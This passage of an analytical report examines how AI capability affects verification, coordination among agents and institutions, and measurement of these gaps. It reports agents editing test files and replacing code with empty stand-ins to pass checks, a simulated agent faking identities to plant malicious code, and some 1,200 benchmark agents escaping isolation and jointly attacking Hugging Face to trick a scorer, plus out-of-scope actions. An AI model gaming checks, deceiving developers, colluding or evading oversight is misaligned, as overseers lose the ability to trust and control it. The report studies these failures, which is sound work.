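A developer could separate the two causes by training several sizes of one model on the same data, with and without penalties for cheating, and giving them all the same tasks. If larger models attempted more shortcuts under both kinds of training, capability would be the cause. If they did so only without the penalties, whether capability leads to more cheating would depend on the training method. The developer would have to count failed attempts as well as successful ones, to avoid mistaking skill at cheating for willingness to cheat. It would also need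 to detect cheating without relying on the model's written reasoning.

Even if training makes cheating rarer, capability can affect how much damage each case does. Several models in ImpossibleBench cheated by editing a test file, which a reviewer can spot and undo in a minute. In AISI's simulations, Astra invented identities and made useful contributions to a software project to win the developers' trust before trying to slip in malicious code.

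## Coordination among many agents

Training and clear instructions can make a single agent more reliable, but several reliable agents can still produce a bad result together, as the two payments agents did when their changes left customers paying an old price. *Coordination loss* measures the damage:

coordination loss = what one agent, or perfectly matched agents, would achieve on the same work − what the group achieves

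The two baselines can lead to different conclusions. Suppose one agent would finish 50 of the payments company's tasks in a week, five perfectly matched agents would finish 200, and the five actual agents finish 120. The group finishes 70 more tasks than the single agent but loses 80 to poor coordination. Researchers usually compare a group with a single agent because they cannot observe a perfectly matched group. A company can use that comparison to decide whether to use a group, but it may miss a large coordination loss when the group outperforms the single agent.

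### Why conflicts can outgrow the group

A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair can conflict. Five agents form 10 pairs, and fifty form 1,225. If every pair has a 1% chance of a conflict, the expected number of conflicts is 0.1 among five agents and about 12 among fifty. The chance per pair would have to fall to about 0.008% for fifty agents to have the same expected number of conflicts as five.

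Most pairs don't have to be managed, however. Suppose the company divides its fifty agents evenly among ten modules, which are parts of the program that interact only through agreed interfaces. Each team of five contains 10 pairs, for a total of 100, and there are 45 pairs of modules. That leaves 145 relationships to manage instead of 1,225. But the interfaces have to cover everything that other modules rely on, and one that did not mention the price cache would not have prevented the stale price.

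A planner, an agent that assigns work to the others, reduces the number of links further because it needs only one to each worker. However, a mistake in its plan can mislead all of them. A merge queue adds finished changes to the program one at a time and tests each against everything accepted so far. Fifty changes then need fifty rounds of testing, and the queue catches only the clashes that the tests expose.

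### What stronger agents change

Optimists expect stronger agents to plan better, tell each other what matters and repair conflicts sooner. A stronger agent can also do more of a job alone, which removes some of the need to coordinate. Pessimists point out that people will run stronger agents in larger numbers and on longer tasks, so more pairs of agents will have more time to produce incompatible work. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so a planner may overlook the same conflicts that its workers miss.

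Incentives can also cause trouble. Suppose the company scores each of ten agents on its own output. Documenting the refund code would reduce one agent's output by 1 point but raise every agent's output, including its own, by 0.3 points. The group's total would rise by 2 points, while the documenting agent's score would fall by 0.7. A more capable agent that optimizes only its own score would be better at noticing that the work lowers it. Scoring the whole group's result would remove the conflict but make it harder to tell which agents did good work.

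### When groups beat a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group. In the simplest, agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. The other three had a planner, debate among the agents, or both. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools, prompts and total computing budget for each arrangement.

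| Task | Single agent's success | Change with the best kind of group | Change with the worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| GitHub issues | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, and they average about zero. Financial analysis suits a group because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. In one example, a group assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary. The coding and command-line tests used only 20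 tasks each, so the small differences there may be noise.

As a group grows, messages take up more of a fixed token budget, leaving each agent less for the work itself. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve that gives about 24 turns of reasoning for three agents and 69 for six, though the figure for six is an extrapolation. Fixing the budget puts groups at a disadvantage they may not face in practice, because a company that wants a job done quickly may be happy to pay for more computing. The budget was also small, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial.

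In the study, errors spread 17.2 times as much among independent agents as in a single agent, but only 4.4 times as much in groups with a planner. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on records of what the agents wrote, not counts of failed tasks. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, independent groups 63.0% and groups with a planner 53.7%. Having a planner check the work therefore helped, but by much less than a reader might expect from the drop from 17.2 to 4.4.

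Kim and colleagues also propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. If so, groups would become less useful on a growing number of tasks as models improve. The evidence for this threshold is suggestive at best. The statistical term behind it was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for similarity among results on the same benchmark. Part of the pattern is also arithmetic, since an 80% improvement on a 57% success rate would exceed 100%.

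More capable models did better overall, but they did not clearly benefit from larger groups. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents, while debating groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best with fewer. Mixing models did not reliably help either. Mixed groups with a planner scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups of only the stronger model, while mixed debating groups scored 2 points higher.

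The best number of agents also depends on what the company is trying to save. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups of agents building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents, but total use kept rising as the groups grew. Low token use also does not mean that the applications worked. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests comparing designs that differ by one agent to see whether the extra agent's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

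### Pairs of coding agents

In CooperBench, Khatua and colleagues tested how well two AI agents can program together. In each of 652 tasks, the agents added different features to separate copies of the same program and could message each other as they worked. A pair succeeded only if its merged code passed the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features.

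Two weaker Qwen models showed a smaller loss, but they seldom succeeded alone, so their success rates had less room to fall. Across the benchmark, the loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. This suggests that the loss could grow at first as models improve and hard tasks become manageable, then shrink as those tasks become easy.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced textual conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. Early planning helped avoid textual conflicts, which occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% of other runs.

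The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% an agent ignored what its partner had clearly told it, in 32% it broke a promise, and in 26% communication failed, for example because nobody answered a question. They suspect that training contributes to the first problem, because models learn to distrust claims they cannot check, and an agent cannot see its partner's copy of the code. A specific commitment, such as the exact inputs and outputs of a function, would give the partner something to build on and test after the merge.

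In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this fall would happen even without conflicts between agents if each additional agent brought another feature that could fail. If each agent independently had the same chance of success, the two-agent result would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. If instead each pair of agents independently had the same chance of fitting together, the same result would imply 32% and 10%. The actual results lie between these estimates, so coordination got harder as the group grew, but more slowly than if every pair had added the same independent risk. This study and the one by Kim and colleagues both used models from 2025, and current ones may coordinate much better.

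### How 64 agents translated Bun

Newer agents have completed at least one very large project together. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. One engineer ran about 50 agent workflows, with up to 64 agents at a time, and merged the result after 11 days in May 2026. Sumner estimates that the work cost about $165,000 at standard prices and would have taken three engineers a year by hand.

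The agents had little to negotiate because the old program already showed what each part should do and how the parts fitted together. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to expressing Zig patterns in Rust, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.

He also separated the agents into 16 teams of four while they removed about 16,000 compiler errors. In each team, one agent fixed the code, two reviewed the changes and one applied corrections. Four teams shared each of four copies of the code. Sixty-four agents form 2,016 pairs, but only 24 pairs of teams shared a copy. Bun's existing test suite, with more than a million checks, then tested whether the parts worked together. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions.

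Even with this preparation, the first full run went wrong within about two minutes. Agents sharing a folder set aside, restored and erased one another's unfinished work until Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. He spent most of the 11 days watching for problems like these, which means he did some of the coordination himself.

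The new version passed the whole test suite on all six platforms, and Sumner reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests. The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before the port), which the team has since fixed. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This is independent evidence that Anthropic uses the new version in a real product, but it does not show that the code is good.

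A single account cannot show how much the agents lost to poor coordination, because nobody translated Bun with one agent or with perfectly coordinated ones for comparison. It also cannot show which precautions were essential. The account may give too favorable a picture, because Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and people are less likely to publish a long account of a failed attempt.

Few projects start with a complete working example and a million checks, and many also have poorer instructions. Bun's guide had to stay accurate for only 11 days, but instructions used for longer can become outdated. Gholinejad examined 452 popular GitHub projects and found that about 49% had an instruction file for coding agents. In the median file that mentioned locations in the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations no longer existed, depending on the counting method.

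### Agents that coordinated against their instructions

Good coordination helps people only if the agents are working towards what those people want. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and intended to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

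The agents organised themselves well. One noticed that others were duplicating work and sent out hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided up further. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The group adopted shared signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks to get information for the others, which a purely selfish agent would not have done.

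This seems to contradict the poor results of coding pairs, but both the work and the models were different. A group searching for a loophole can succeed despite many individual failures that would ruin a shared program. If 100 agents each have an independent 1% chance of finding a loophole, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds it and can tell the rest. A program with 100 parts, each with an independent 99% chance of fitting, has only a 37% chance that all of them fit.

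The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they put much of their joint effort into getting around this check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented it. Over a thousand agents working together did not correct the error, and their messages may have spread it.

An agent's *principals* are the people or organisations it is supposed to act for. The agents coordinated well with one another but badly with their principals at OpenAI, and they joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. The size of the coordination loss therefore depends on whose goals it is measured against. Better coordination was a gain for a group trying to trick the scorer, but OpenAI would have been much better off with 1,200 isolated agents that failed their impossible tasks. The CooperBench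 pairs had the opposite problem, since they worked on the features people had assigned but could not make their code fit together.

The investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. They studied agents that had joined the message board, a small share of those OpenAI launched, so the incident shows that agents can organise on this scale but not how often they would.

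Making agents better at cooperating would not have prevented the attack, and might have made it more effective. Stronger isolation would have restricted the agents' communication, and a way to report an impossible task might have removed part of the motive. In the earlier experiments with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated far less often when it could hand the task to a person.

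## Coordination among institutions and competitors

A company can coordinate its own agents with a planner and a merge queue, but nobody has the authority to impose these on separate companies, volunteer projects and governments. These institutions still depend on one another's work, and a better generator in one can create a burden for another.

### A queue that many senders share

Anyone can report a security flaw to an open-source project. The sender may gain money or credit, while the project's maintainers, often volunteers, have to check the report.

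Suppose a project pays $500 for each genuine flaw. Its volunteers have 100 hours a week and spend five hours on each report, so they can read 20. A report costs its sender $10 in time and computing, and 5% of reports are genuine. If the volunteers read every report, each would bring its sender $25 on average, a profit of $15, so people keep sending them. With N reports a week, of which volunteers read 20 at random, the average profit is

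(20 / N) × 5% × $500 − $10

This falls to zero at 50 reports. Volunteers then leave 30 unread each week, and on average only one of the 20 they read is genuine.

Now suppose a better model raises the genuine share to 50%. The volunteers find ten genuine flaws a week instead of one. But reporting has also become more profitable, so submissions grow to 500 a week. Of the 250 genuine reports, 240 go unread, so the backlog is much larger even though the volunteers are more productive.

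In the example, every report takes the same amount of work, and each genuine report identifies a different flaw. In practice, genuine reports take longer because somebody has to fix the flaw, and several people may report the same one.

### What happened when curl's reports improved

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, complained in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that bad reports were exhausting the project. It was receiving about two reports a week. About 20% were "AI slop", and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total, and some of them may have had only three hours a week for curl.

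The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026. From March, the reports were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to its earlier level of 15–16%, while reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". By late May the project was getting more than one report a day, according to his *curl up 2026 summary*.

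Two reports a week, 5% of them genuine, would yield one vulnerability every ten weeks, while seven a week at 15% would yield about one a week. The actual increase was larger. Stenberg's blog, in the posts around *curl on OSS-Scanner*, records that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November.

Valid reports therefore rose sharply. Invented ones had nearly disappeared since the spring, but many reports still did not describe a vulnerability. About 43% described an ordinary bug, and roughly 40% described neither a bug nor a vulnerability. At seven reports a week, that 40% is about three a week, more than curl's average weekly total in early 2025. So false reports became less absurd and a smaller share of the queue, but their number probably didn't fall.

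The genuine reports added a different kind of work. For each one, Stenberg confirms the flaw, writes a patch, finds when the flaw first appeared and writes a public advisory. He was already working more than 50 hours a week and was considering cutting back.

Most of the flaws were minor, but ignoring the reports would have been dangerous. In September, Anthropic's scanner found a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. An attack would have been difficult because it needed an upload of about the right size and a particular arrangement of memory. The curl project still rated the flaw HIGH, its second most serious level, and brought its next release forward.

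The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had more trouble with duplicate bug reports. In May 2026 its lead developer, Linus Torvalds, called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. People using the same tools were finding the same bugs, often on the same day, and maintainers spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that they had already fixed the problem.

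*Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Nurpmeso, 2026) notes that in July the kernel project published 432 CVEs, which are numbered public records of security flaws, in about 31 hours. The count is a poor measure of danger, because a CVE can describe a trivial flaw, and the count does not show how many of the flaws AI found. But anyone who maintains a Linux system had to decide which of the 432 mattered.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

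In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. It says progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them.

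The scans produced 23,019 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or hypotheses about flaws before any triage. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of the candidates that the model had rated serious. They judged 90.6% of these real and 62.4% serious.

Maintainers may define a vulnerability more strictly than a scanner does. In November Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, nearly all of which it rated minor. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected three as not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The second figure is low partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for what counts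 as one.

In Anthropic's public record, fixes have lagged behind disclosure. The May figures below come from a message on the Openwall (2026) mailing list, and the November figures come from Anthropic's vulnerability dashboard (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
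| Share known to be patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. Although the share of flaws patched doubled, the number without a known patch tripled.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many disclosures were recent, it had probably missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded, with some asking it to send reports more slowly. The first reason was much weaker by November. The industry's usual deadline for a fix is 90 days, and the flaws disclosed by 22 May had been reported more than five months earlier. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, fewer than 40% of them would have been fixed.

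The second reason could still matter, but outsiders cannot easily check how much. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. The security company VulnCheck found that some patches came out before Anthropic reported the flaws, so maintainers or other researchers had probably found those flaws first. Some maintainers may also have decided that a reported flaw did not need a patch.

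Companies that find flaws in their own code seem to fix them faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Users of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas an open-source fix usually requires a volunteer and a disclosure process. The comparison is rough because the models, flaws and available staff differed, but it suggests that much of the delay comes from a coordination gap between institutions.

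Users having to install a patch adds another delay. A large American power company asked Stenberg to update an old copy of curl's library on its Windows computers. He could not do so safely, because another application had installed the file and only that application's maker knew how to replace it, as he describes in the posts around *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Each CVE also creates work for security teams around the world. The project that publishes it doesn't bear that burden, so the shared-queue problem recurs downstream.

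### Attempts to protect the queue

Projects have tried or considered several ways to reduce the load. Stenberg's posts provide the evidence for curl.

| Remedy | What happened |
|---|---|
| Lower senders' reputation scores, or ban them | Little effect on newcomers, who can open new accounts |
| Charge a fee, refundable for good reports | Not tried; Stenberg thought it hostile to an open project |
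| Stop paying for reports | Slop vanished, but Stenberg credits better tools; volume rose |
| Accept no reports for a month | Maintainers recovered, but reports resumed afterwards |
| Handle minor flaws in public | Began on 26 October 2026 |

A fee would work in the earlier example if the project could set it correctly. If 5% of reports were genuine, a $15 fee would cut submissions to the 20 that volunteers can read. If 50% were genuine, the fee would have to be $240. Refunding the fee for genuine reports would be kinder to careful senders, but somebody would still have to read each report before deciding on the refund.

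curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with support contracts. The pause worked better than one might expect. Stenberg said maintainers felt relief within days and could work on features again. No serious incident had come to light when the pause ended, though he acknowledged it was too soon to know. A curl release in October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, so the month off had not reduced the underlying problem.

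Handling minor flaws in public lets other people help assess them and lets those reporting flaws see what others have already reported. In posts collected with *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg accepts that it also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws. For that reason, curl still handles serious flaws in private.

Senders can also do some of the checking. Anthropic has security firms reproduce many flaws before it reports them, which shifts part of the burden from volunteers to Anthropic. But as of May, it had also sent 1,129 reports without this step because maintainers asked for them directly. Checking reports first reduces false alarms but not the backlog of genuine flaws waiting to be fixed.

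AI could also sort the incoming reports. curl already uses AI tools to review proposed code changes, and Stenberg says they help prevent new bugs. But he finds that AI is bad at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, which is the most important decision in sorting reports. A tool that proposes patches may help more, though people at curl usually still had to work out the fix themselves.

Academic conferences have a remedy that curl lacks. If AI helps researchers write more papers, a conference can require authors to review other people's. When every paper needs three reviews and its authors must write three, the number of reviews keeps up with submissions, regardless of the reviews' quality. Curl can't count on its reporters to do the same, because a stranger who reports one flaw may not know the code well enough to assess other reports.

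### When more searching favours attackers, then defenders

The same tools can help attackers. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more, this can favour attack at first and defence later. Software flaws were one of their examples.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability f, independently of each other. Defenders fix a share g of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. The average number left for attackers is

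100 × f × (1 − g × f)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | 70 |
| 99% | 1 | 74 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, more searching by both sides gives attackers more flaws to use until each side finds half of them, and fewer after that. If defenders fix half or less of what they find, more searching by both sides always gives attackers more to use. Under this model, a faster flaw-finder helps defence only where people can patch quickly enough.

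The 12% on Anthropic's dashboard is a reason to doubt that open-source projects as a whole have passed the turning point. It does not measure g directly, since patches may still arrive and attackers may not have found the same flaws. Curl, which fixes most of its confirmed flaws by the next release, is in a much better position.

The duplicate reports that annoy kernel maintainers are a hopeful sign, because they suggest that separate searches can find the same flaws. The model assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. If they instead use the same tools and find exactly the same flaws, defenders who fix everything in time leave attackers with none. Timing matters because attackers can also use those tools to find the flaws.

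Developers also have to fix flaws faster than they create new ones. Stenberg says AI searches may plateau within a few years, as earlier automated testing did. There was some sign of this in May. Earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, and when a Mythos scan reported five more "confirmed" vulnerabilities, the maintainers agreed with only one. But the HIGH flaw turned up four months later, so the plateau had not arrived. Even if few flaws remain, an attacker may need only one.

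### When skipping checks pays

Maintainers suffer because senders don't have to do the reviewing. Competing AI developers have a related problem, because a company that checks its model carefully is delayed while other people share the benefit.

Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and proper checks would take two extra weeks. A company that delays alone loses $20 million in sales, $15 million of which goes to its rival. If both delay, each loses $5 million. The checks reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 1%, an average saving of $40 million. But the company would bear only a quarter of the damage, so its own benefit is $10 million. The company gains or loses the following amounts compared with both companies skipping the checks.

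| | Rival checks | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks | +$5 million | −$10 million |
| Company skips | +$15 million | $0 |

The company earns more by skipping the check whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both checked. If the company had to pay 60% of the damage, it would check regardless of what its rival did, because its benefit from checking would rise to $24 million.

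Greater capability changes both sides of this calculation. If a stronger model could cause a $3 billion accident, the company's own benefit from checking would rise to $30 million, enough to justify the company delaying on its own. But if the stronger model also doubled the sales at stake, skipping the check would again be more profitable.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that even well-meaning developers have competitive reasons to neglect risks that fall on others. It cites reports that leading companies fell short of safety commitments and rushed releases. A policy change at Anthropic fits this account. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors.

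Yet that summer OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks after disclosing intrusions by its own models. These pauses show that a company will accept some delay without a binding agreement. But they were short, limited to certain activities and prompted by incidents that could have damaged the companies themselves. The pledge would have applied to development as a whole, possibly for much longer, so the pauses are weak evidence that a company would stop for a danger that mainly threatened others.

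In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force. In the example, a promise alone changes none of the numbers in the table. An auditor could change them if its findings reached customers, insurers or courts, because skipping checks would then cost the company more. The accord's effect on those numbers depends on what auditors are allowed to see and publish.

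### Whether states can check each other

Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. A state may refuse to limit its AI development if it cannot tell whether its rivals are limiting theirs. More capable AI could make this harder or easier to find out.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how states could verify where AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether a safety test used the right model. They expect current approaches to become less reliable as AI improves. One reason is that security plans assume few attackers are very strong. A top state operation today might have the strength of about 1,000 people working for years, but with AI systems as good as human experts, it might have the strength of closer to 100,000.

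They also point out that AI could speed up research while inspectors still rely on hardware that takes years to replace. AI might break the encryption that protects a monitoring device, or find a way to make advanced chips outside the factories that inspectors watch. A misaligned AI that helped run the inspections could sabotage them.

Better training methods can make secret training harder to detect. If developers can split a training run among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, inspectors have to look for much smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to reveal a secret site reliably. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory, since only a few companies can make them.

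Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about combining methods. They describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into chips
- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

If each layer had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, all six would miss it only about 1.6% of the time. But capable AI could make the layers more likely to fail together. If one AI-assisted operation defeated all three technical layers, the chance that all six would miss the violation would rise to 12.5%.

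The layers that depend on people can also weaken. Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A secret project that used AI for most of its research would need fewer people, so fewer could report it. The technical layers have a different weakness today, because developers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the equipment.

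Capable AI could also help inspectors by searching for weaknesses in monitoring devices before a rival finds them, or by comparing a data centre's records with its power use. Scher and Thiergart describe a more ambitious use, in which two states agree on an AI system they both trust to examine a secret model and reveal only whether it meets the agreed rules. That would remove a major obstacle, since states rarely want to show rivals their best technology.

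Advocates of AI coordination tools hope for similar help in negotiations. Suppose one state would accept any limit up to 100,000 chips per training run, and the other insists on a limit of at least 60,000. Each might hide its position to get a better deal, and the talks might fail. A mediating system given both positions could report, without revealing either number, that an agreement is possible. But both states would need to know that the system was neutral and had not been tampered with. Scher and Thiergart think mutually trusted AI requires favourable advances in the technology.

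Which side of the argument is right may therefore depend on timing. Inspectors can already use whistleblower programmes and site visits, but secure chips and monitoring devices may take years to develop. If states start developing them only when AI can already do expert research, they may have to build the equipment while their rivals use the same AI to defeat it.

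## Measurements that would show the gaps narrowing or widening

Many arguments about the three gaps depend on whether generators improve faster than checkers, whether an agent's guesses improve faster than its tasks lengthen, or whether flaws are found faster than they are fixed. Measuring both rates in each comparison over several generations of models would settle much of this. Most studies instead test the models available in one month, or follow companies as they start using AI.

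### Eight measures

| Gap | Measure | How to calculate it | The gap narrows if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Detection rate | Wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs, for a fixed amount of reviewer time per output | Rises |
| Verification | Checking ratio | Hours of checking ÷ hours a skilled person would need to produce the same output | Falls |
| Verification | Escaped errors | Wrong outputs that pass checking in a month | Falls |
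| Intent | Cost of vagueness | Success rate with full instructions − success rate with vague ones | Falls |
| Intent | Out-of-scope actions | Unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs | Falls |
| Coordination | Group advantage | A group's success rate − a single agent's, on the same tasks and budget | Rises |
| Coordination | Duplicated work | Hours spent unknowingly repeating other agents' work ÷ all hours | Falls |
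| Coordination | Repair time | Median days from a valid report to a fix | Falls |

Each measure can improve without the verification gap narrowing. A reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%, so detection rates are comparable only if the share of good outputs rejected stays fixed. The checking ratio, which is review time divided by the time an engineer would have needed to write the change, falls if reviewers skim, so it is comparable only at a constant detection rate. If a reviewer spends two hours on a change worth eight hours of work, the ratio is 0.25. If the next model delivers changes worth 40 hours and each takes 20 hours to review, the ratio doubles to 0.5. The number of escaped errors depends on the volume of output, so it measures the consequences of the verification gap more than its size.

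How researchers choose the outputs also matters. Where possible, Zhou and colleagues gave each checker four correct and four wrong solutions to a problem. This is an efficient way to measure detection by a machine, but human reviewers may be more alert when half the outputs are wrong than in ordinary work, where perhaps one in 25 is.

Loan decisions are sometimes checked long after they are made, so a bank could measure the share of six-month-old decisions that an auditor can reconstruct. In one of Han's credit experiments, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, but this took it across the cut-off, so the new model could not reproduce the old refusal. The bank should also measure how well the system tells applicants apart, because a system that refuses everybody is perfectly reproducible. Han found a similar case, in which a system gave fully reproducible results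 but no longer distinguished between applicants.

### Measuring intent and coordination

The tests by Huang and colleagues show how to measure the effect of vague instructions. Their agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions and in an average of 19.7% across the six vague versions, a drop of about 57 percentage points. If a later model scored 90% and 35%, the drop would be almost the same, at 55 points, but the model would keep 39% of its success rate with full instructions instead of 26%. Researchers should therefore publish both success rates.

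Measurements should also repeat each task. With vague instructions, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed more tasks than GLM-5.3 at least once in three tries (39.9% against 36.1%), but fewer tasks all three times (11.0% against 12.3%). A company that runs an agent once and uses the result may prefer the more consistent model.

Part of the harm from vagueness comes from missing facts that nobody could have guessed. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) gave 50 incomplete descriptions of research ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol, first alone and then with the missing detail. Two people who did not know which version they were reading judged 14% of the specifications written without the detail ready to use, compared with 98% of those written with it. The detail came from an answer key, so 98% is an upper limit on what asking good questions could achieve. Adding a third condition, in which the agent can ask questions and somebody answers,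 would show how much of this difference an agent can make up by asking.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as out of scope if the user did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a sensitive location listed in advance. In one of the paper's 500 scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. Agents did something out of scope in 10.8% of about 7,500 runs. This rate counts each such run once, whether the agent deletes one file or fifty, so a count of actions would be needed to tell those runs apart.

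The wording of a test prompt can hide an agent's tendency to overstep. When the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped in 76 scenarios. Without that statement, it overstepped in 17.1%. The effect was only 2.6 points in the larger set of scenarios, where other features also varied. The harness made a bigger difference, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepping in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. Comparisons between model generations therefore must use the same prompts and harness.

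Ji and colleagues distinguish violations in which an agent acts on the wrong object from those in which it acts more broadly than necessary. Their program checks what changed in the system during each run against a list of what should have changed, so no person or model has to judge the result. Agents crossed at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. This is more than five times the rate that Qu and colleagues found, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, and many of Ji's instructions are deliberately vague. Only results from the same benchmark over time can show whether the gap is narrowing.

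Tests of group advantage need difficult tasks, because once a single agent succeeds 90% of the time, no group can beat it by more than 10 percentage points. Duplicated work is easiest to measure in a queue of reports. If 100 reports describe 60 different flaws, 40% are duplicates. Cases where two agents check the same result on purpose should not count as duplicated work. Researchers could also count what *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) calls unsanctioned delegation, in which an agent launches more sub-agents than the user allowed or gives them permissions it had no right to pass on.

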